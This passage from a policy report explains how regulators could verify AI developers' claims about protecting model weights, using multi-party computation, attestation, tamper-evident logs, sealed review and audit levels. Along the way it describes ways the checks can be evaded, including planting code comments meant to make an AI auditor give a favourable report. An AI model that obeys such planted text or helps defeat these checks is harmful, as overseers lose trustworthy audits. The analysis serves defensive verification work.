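| C's 1 failure | 905 | 333 | 763 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 547 | 371 | 091 |

Each developer announces only the last row of its column. The three announced numbers add up to 1,009, and the last three digits give the total of 9 failures. B sees the 877 that A sent it, but can't learn anything about A's 3 failures from that number without A's other parts.

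Researchers at MIT have used multi-party computation on real security data. Their system, SCRAM, calculates on encrypted data it can't read, rather than on random parts. Each company then uses its own secret key to help unlock only the answer, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*. In a first trial, six companies learned their combined losses from security breaches, how widely they had adopted various controls, and which failed controls had cost the most, according to Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum*. The researchers planned a larger trial with 60 to 70 companies. Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* describes a later version that also hides who took part.

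Such figures would help an insurer set a price or a regulator decide which control to examine first, but they wouldn't show whether a particular developer's claim is true. The method also accepts whatever numbers the parties enter, so a developer that had 30 failures can enter 3.

The small number of frontier developers is another problem. If A and B share their counts after learning that the total is 9, they can subtract their combined 8 failures and find that C had 1. With 60 companies, 59 would have to collude to learn the last one's count. A regulator could reduce the risk by including other companies that protect similar assets, such as cloud providers, though the total would then be less informative about AI developers.

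### Information barriers and nuclear warheads

All these methods start with digital data, which a computer can hash and compare exactly. Checking a nuclear warhead is harder. Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. Measuring the radiation would help, but a detailed measurement could reveal how the weapon works.

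An information barrier is equipment that takes the sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. It serves the same purpose as the program in a TEE, but neither side can easily trust it. The host state worries that it stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to always show green.

The two sides could build ten identical boxes together and let the inspector choose one at random for the measurement. He would take the other nine apart before any box went near a warhead. If the host had rigged one box, the inspector would have a 90% chance of finding it, provided he could recognise the tampering. If the host had rigged two or more, at least one would be among the nine. The host would keep the used box after the measurement, so the inspector couldn't extract anything from it.

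Even a trustworthy box needs something to compare the container with. Two radiation measurements of the same object are never exactly alike, so comparing hashes won't work, and the two sides have to agree on how large a difference to allow. If they compare the container with another warhead, they also need to know that the other warhead is genuine, because if the host supplied a dummy, every matching dummy would get a green light. A server that matches a reference value raises the same problem when the developer supplied that value.

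AI developers are easier to check in this respect, because an expert can inspect the approved configuration and compute its exact hash. An information barrier might still be useful for physical evidence. A box could photograph every rack in a server hall, count the machines, and show only whether the count matches the list.

### What a verdict is worth

A genuine verdict can still mislead, most easily when the developer hides other verdicts. Imamura notes that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Suppose a test that feeds a program random inputs has a 70% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the developer runs it five times, there is an 83% chance that at least one run misses the flaw. The certificate for that run would be genuine but would contain no record of the other four.

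The check may also test for the wrong property. Bandit looks for security problems common in Python programs. It doesn't check a company's own rules, so if the company requires two approvals to release the weights, a well-written program that releases them after one could pass. If the developer chooses the property, it will naturally choose one that its program has.

Even when it checks the right property, the tool may miss a flaw. A zero-knowledge proof can make it practically certain that the tool reported no problems, but it doesn't make the tool better at finding them. Because the tool is public, the developer can also run it beforehand and change the code until the warning goes away while the flaw remains. If the auditor is an AI model, the developer could try out comments in the code that lead it to give a good report.

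The verdict may apply to a different system from the one customers use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model is too large for the trusted execution environment (TEE) could test a lower-precision version, prove that it came from the full model, and treat the result as an approximation. Customers would then use a model that was not itself tested. Berrang and colleagues guard against a swap by tying each proof to a commitment, which fixes the secret system without revealing it. But the proof doesn't show that the committed system is the one running on the servers. The regulator needs remote attestation or an inspector to establish that, so it still has to trust the hardware or a person.

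### Checks that the regulator prescribes

Imamura argues that relying parties should counter selective presentation by prescribing the checks they require, instead of accepting whatever verdicts a developer presents. A regulator could specify the tool, its version, its settings and the property to check. It could also require the developer to commit to the hash of its source code before the regulator picks the random inputs. The audit program could register every run in a tamper-evident log before starting it, so the developer couldn't hide an unfavourable run.

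The regulator has to know enough to choose a good property for the developer to prove. Sadeghi and Stüble observed in 2004 that even companies that wanted a property enforced couldn't specify it formally. An expert who has read the approval program in a sealed room could write a much better property than an official who hasn't, and could check that it doesn't disclose too much.

The regulator could also keep some of the checks secret so that the developer can't rehearse for them. Imamura's design makes the audit's settings public, but the one Schnabl and colleagues built hides the auditor's tests from the developer. A regulator could combine the two designs to keep both the checks and the code secret.

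Secret checks could reveal details of the developer's system even if each one returns only a yes or no. If the alarm threshold is a whole number of gigabytes from 1 to 1,000, someone who can ask "Is it above 500?" and keep halving the range will find it in at most ten questions. The developer should therefore insist on limiting the number of secret checks, or on having an independent expert read them before they run and reject any that ask for a detail instead of testing the claim.

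## Applying the techniques together to one claim

A regulator that wants to rely on the claim that "no single employee can copy the flagship model's weights out of the company" has to combine several techniques, because none of them can show this alone. It also has to apply them in an order that stops the developer from adjusting its evidence to fit what a checker has already found.

### One check in seven steps

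This invented example covers one calendar year at a developer with 400 listed machines in two halls and about 12,000 reads of the weights.

In November, before the year begins, the developer commits to an inventory of every machine that holds the weights. Each row gives a machine's serial number, its position and the public key of its attestation chip. The regulator receives 400 hashes, one per row, so it learns how many machines there are but not where they are. The developer and the regulator also have to agree on what counts as a copy. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may have many versions of a model, including checkpoints, variants tuned for particular customers, and custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls. A tuned variant has a different hash from the flagship model but might be almost as useful to a thief, so the inventory should include the machines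 that hold it.

Harack and colleagues suggest a similar commitment for states that are afraid to reveal all their sensitive sites at once. They warn that such a commitment could contain a lie if nobody ever opens it. So in December, inspectors visit both halls, and the developer opens the list for them. The inspectors count the machines and look up each serial number on the list. Then they disconnect a few machines at a time from the network, plug in a laptop and send each one a random number, which its chip must sign with the key on the list. A disconnected machine can't pass the number to another machine to sign. At five minutes each, 400 machines take about 33 hours. The inspectors also seal the cases and compare the total with purchase and electricity records. They tell the regulator how many machines they found and whether any were missing from the list, but keep the serial numbers and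 the layout to themselves.

From January, a verifier challenges every machine each hour and compares its report with reference values that an expert has already computed in a sealed room. These values cover the approval program, its settings and the program that writes the access log. The regulator gets a monthly count of matching, failed and missing reports, without learning what software the machines run.

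The storage system records each request in a tamper-evident log before it releases the weights. Every hour the developer sends the log's top digest to three outside witnesses, and the regulator accepts only digests that two of them have signed. A year of hourly digests takes up about half a megabyte. The regulator learns the number of records, which may include dummies, but nothing about their contents.

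The following January, the regulator rolls dice to select 59 reads. A program has already searched all 12,000 records for missing approvals and reported only the number it found, so an expert can focus on whether the approvals were genuine. In a sealed room, he compares the approval times with the building's door records and questions some of the approvers. He also reads the file on every exception, because part D of the claim allows no unreviewed exceptions. The regulator learns the number and kind of deviations, but the names stay in the room, except for any the expert remembers.

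In February, testers begin a 12-week simulated attack, first with an engineer's account and later with an administrator's. They try to copy a file of random numbers that stands in for the weights. They also try to read the file without leaving a record, and to run an altered program without changing the server's attestation report. Attestation continues throughout, so the regulator knows whether the testers attacked the configuration that the expert approved. The regulator also learns what access the testers had, whether they copied the file and how many of their steps the defenders noticed. Only the developer and the testers know which routes the testers tried.

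After the developer has repaired any serious weaknesses and the testers have tried them again, the regulator publishes a conclusion like this one:

"Throughout the year, the 400 listed machines reported the approved configuration, and we have accounted for all missed reports. Every recorded read had two approvals, and 59 chosen at random were genuine. Testers with one employee's access tried for 12 weeks to copy a test file and failed. We searched two halls and no other sites. We did not test an attacker who bribes two employees. This conclusion lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the developer changes the approval program or opens another hall."

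Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings include their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An attacker would learn the sample size and how many machines hold the weights, but not how to reach those machines.

### What each technique contributes

| Technique | Parts it supports | What it leaves unchecked | What it leaks | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
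| Sealed review | C; D for recorded exceptions | Whether the servers run the code in the room | Whatever readers remember or write down | The readers |
| Embedded assessment | C and D; A, B and E to some extent | Places and people the inspectors never reach | Much of what they see and overhear | The inspectors, and staff to speak honestly |
| Intermediary | Whichever parts it examines | Anything outside its scope | Details to the intermediary, a conclusion to the regulator | The intermediary's skill and independence |
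| Random sampling | B, C and D, up to a stated deviation rate | Rare deviations and items missing from the list | The selected items, to the checker | Whoever compiled the list and made the draw |
| Simulated attack | E | Stronger attackers and untried routes | Routes that work, to the testers | The testers, and whoever set their limits |
| Tamper-evident log | C and D | Unrecorded events and records that were false from the start | The number and timing of records | The witnesses and the software that writes the log |
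| Remote attestation | B | Unlisted machines and flaws in approved software | Software versions, to the verifier | The chip's maker, the verifier and whoever guards the hardware |
| Proofs that disclose only a verdict | C, together with attestation | Whether the property is the right one | The property and the verdict | The proof software, or the maker of a trusted execution environment (TEE) |

Part A, the claim that every copy of the weights is on a listed machine, has the least support. Only embedded inspectors or an intermediary that searches the site can look for unlisted machines, and they can search only the places they know about.

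### The combined argument

If all seven steps go well, the regulator can argue as follows:

1. Every copy of the weights is on one of the 400 listed machines.
2. Those machines ran the approved configuration all year.
3. The approved configuration releases the weights only after two approvals and a record in the log.
4. The two approvals for each read came from two people, and somebody reviewed every exception.
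5. A capable attacker with one employee's access has no way round these controls.
6. Therefore, no single employee can copy the weights out of the company.

The fifth premise has to cover an employee who obtains two genuine approvals and then keeps the data.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the regulator is 90% sure of each, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 59% sure that they are all true. Extra work on a strong premise adds little. If the regulator is 70% sure of the first premise and 95% sure of each of the others, its combined confidence should be about 57%. Raising one of the others to 99% brings that to 59%, while raising the first to 80% brings it to 65%.

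### An unlisted copy

If an engineer left a backup of the weights in a third building, one person could walk out with it even though every attestation report and access record was in order. Harack and colleagues explain that a party can easily show a checker what it has declared but has great difficulty showing that nothing else exists. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise groups covert projects separately in its list of 28 ways to check compliance.

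Checkers can limit the scale of hidden activity by accounting for a scarce resource it needs. If a developer has 10,000 AI chips and can account for the work of 9,900, any hidden training on its chips has to fit on the other 100. But this doesn't help much with a stored copy of the weights, because a terabyte of weights fits on one drive and needs no AI chips until somebody runs the model.

Monitoring network traffic would help more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that the traffic matches its declared work. If a terabyte had left the data centre, the developer would then have to explain why. The method wouldn't reveal a copy made earlier or carried out on a drive, and the paper excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

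Releasing the decryption key only to attested machines would make a stolen copy less useful. The regulator can also pay for information. The most demanding kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe includes rewards for employees who report theft or unaccounted computing power. An engineer who knows about the third building could save inspectors months of searching.

### Other places where the argument fails

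The log and the attestation reports can both pass their checks and still be misleading if the reference values don't cover the program that writes the log. An administrator could replace that program with one that always writes "two approvals". The witnesses would sign the digests, and the search of all 12,000 records would find nothing wrong. This is why the example's approved configuration includes the logging program, and why the testers try to read the file without leaving a record.

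Several checks may also depend on one supplier. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheat with a 20% chance of defeating one check and a 5% chance of defeating another has a 1% chance of defeating both, if the checks are independent. But if both checks rely on the same make of chip, and any flaw that defeats the second also defeats the first, the chance of defeating both is 5%. To reduce this dependence, the developer could run the log on a different make of chip from the servers, and the expert who computes the reference values shouldn't work for the firm that reads the records.

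Changes after the visit are the hardest to handle because the developer has to keep working. It may open another hall in March, and the 400 listed machines would still send good reports. The regulator could require the developer to add each new machine to the committed inventory before it receives a key, and send inspectors back without notice. An administrator who can bypass the key service could still ignore the rule, so the testers should attack that service too.

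### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, published in January 2026, let a regulator describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to audits of a developer's safety and security as a whole, so the costs are for a whole audit, not for checking a single claim.

| Level | Duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
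| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | At least months | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; failures of basic security controls | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
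| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

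They describe the costs as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". They consider the third level at least very difficult today and the fourth infeasible, though they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if substantial investment began soon. Even the second level is ambitious. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the access required at that level and above as the most expansive audit scope its authors know of in the literature.

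The seven-step check uses attestation and tamper-evident logs, which belong to the fourth level, but it wouldn't reach that level because a fourth-level audit also involves several teams with no shared dependencies, and people who take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The check might come close to the third level for the listed machines. For a hidden copy, it would probably be no better than a second-level audit, which can't detect long-running concealment.

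### Pilots since January

The longest assessments announced since then mainly concern how models behave. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike in the earlier review of redactions, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can only require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

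Employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who studies alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. The team's access is therefore modelled on a risk assessor's, but checking this claim would require the access of an engineer who guards the weights.

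Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consultancy that was already its business partner, to work as an embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will report which questions it couldn't assess. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level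 access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

Four months is long enough for a second-level audit, but OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions that his institute also plans pilot audits, but he gives no details. No one appears to have tried a combined check of how well a developer protects its weights.

### Layers of checks between states

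Baker and colleagues consider a much harder case, in which a state is determined to cheat on an agreement about large-scale AI. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
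- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

They expect that a state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about whistleblowers. They assume that whistleblower programmes won't work for militaries or secret government projects, because a state can keep the secret among loyal staff and threaten their families. If both groups are right, no layer that depends on the other state's cooperation is reliable today when that state is determined to cheat.

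A company's claims are easier to verify than a state's. A company can't imprison an engineer who talks, and a court can order it to hand over its purchase records. Interviews and whistleblowers should therefore be more useful to a domestic regulator than to a rival state, although the dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees there more cautious. Of the technical layers, network monitors seem the most relevant to stolen weights, because they could detect a large transfer even if every server reported the approved configuration.

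### Whether the full set is disproportionate

Critics could reasonably object that a domestic regulator doesn't need checks designed for hostile states. If the full set cost $5 million a year, a developer just above the Illinois act's threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it. The developer would also have to let in more outsiders. Harack and colleagues warn that a combination of checks may endanger security more than any one alone. If 14 inspectors, readers, testers and verifier staff each have a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, there is a 13% chance that at least one does.

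The full set of techniques might not meet the criteria that Fist, Khan and colleagues propose for policies on automated AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and that it should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. But they support faster development of verification technology.

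California's frontier AI law takes a lighter approach. It lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies can verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step, but expect that California will have to strengthen its system for assessing developers.

The objection is a good reason not to carry out all seven steps at every developer every year, but a regulator can match the checks to the stakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest lower levels where a mistaken audit would do less harm, and higher ones where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If a theft would do $1 billion of harm, a check that costs $3 million is worth it if it lowers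 the chance of theft by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the theft would do only $30 million of harm, the same check would have to lower the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

Hashing an inventory and a year of access records takes little effort, and a developer can't do it retroactively once a regulator becomes suspicious. A regulator could therefore require every developer to make these commitments from the start, and open a few at random each year. The regulator could add attestation and sealed reading for the most capable models, and simulated attacks where a stolen model would do the most harm. A serious incident or an unexplained refusal of access could move a developer to a more demanding set of checks.

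Even the lighter checks need independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September that set standards for verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both laws, warns that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. After a lighter check, the regulator should publish a narrower conclusion. If it has opened only a few committed records, it can say that those records were in order, but it can't conclude that no single employee can copy the weights.
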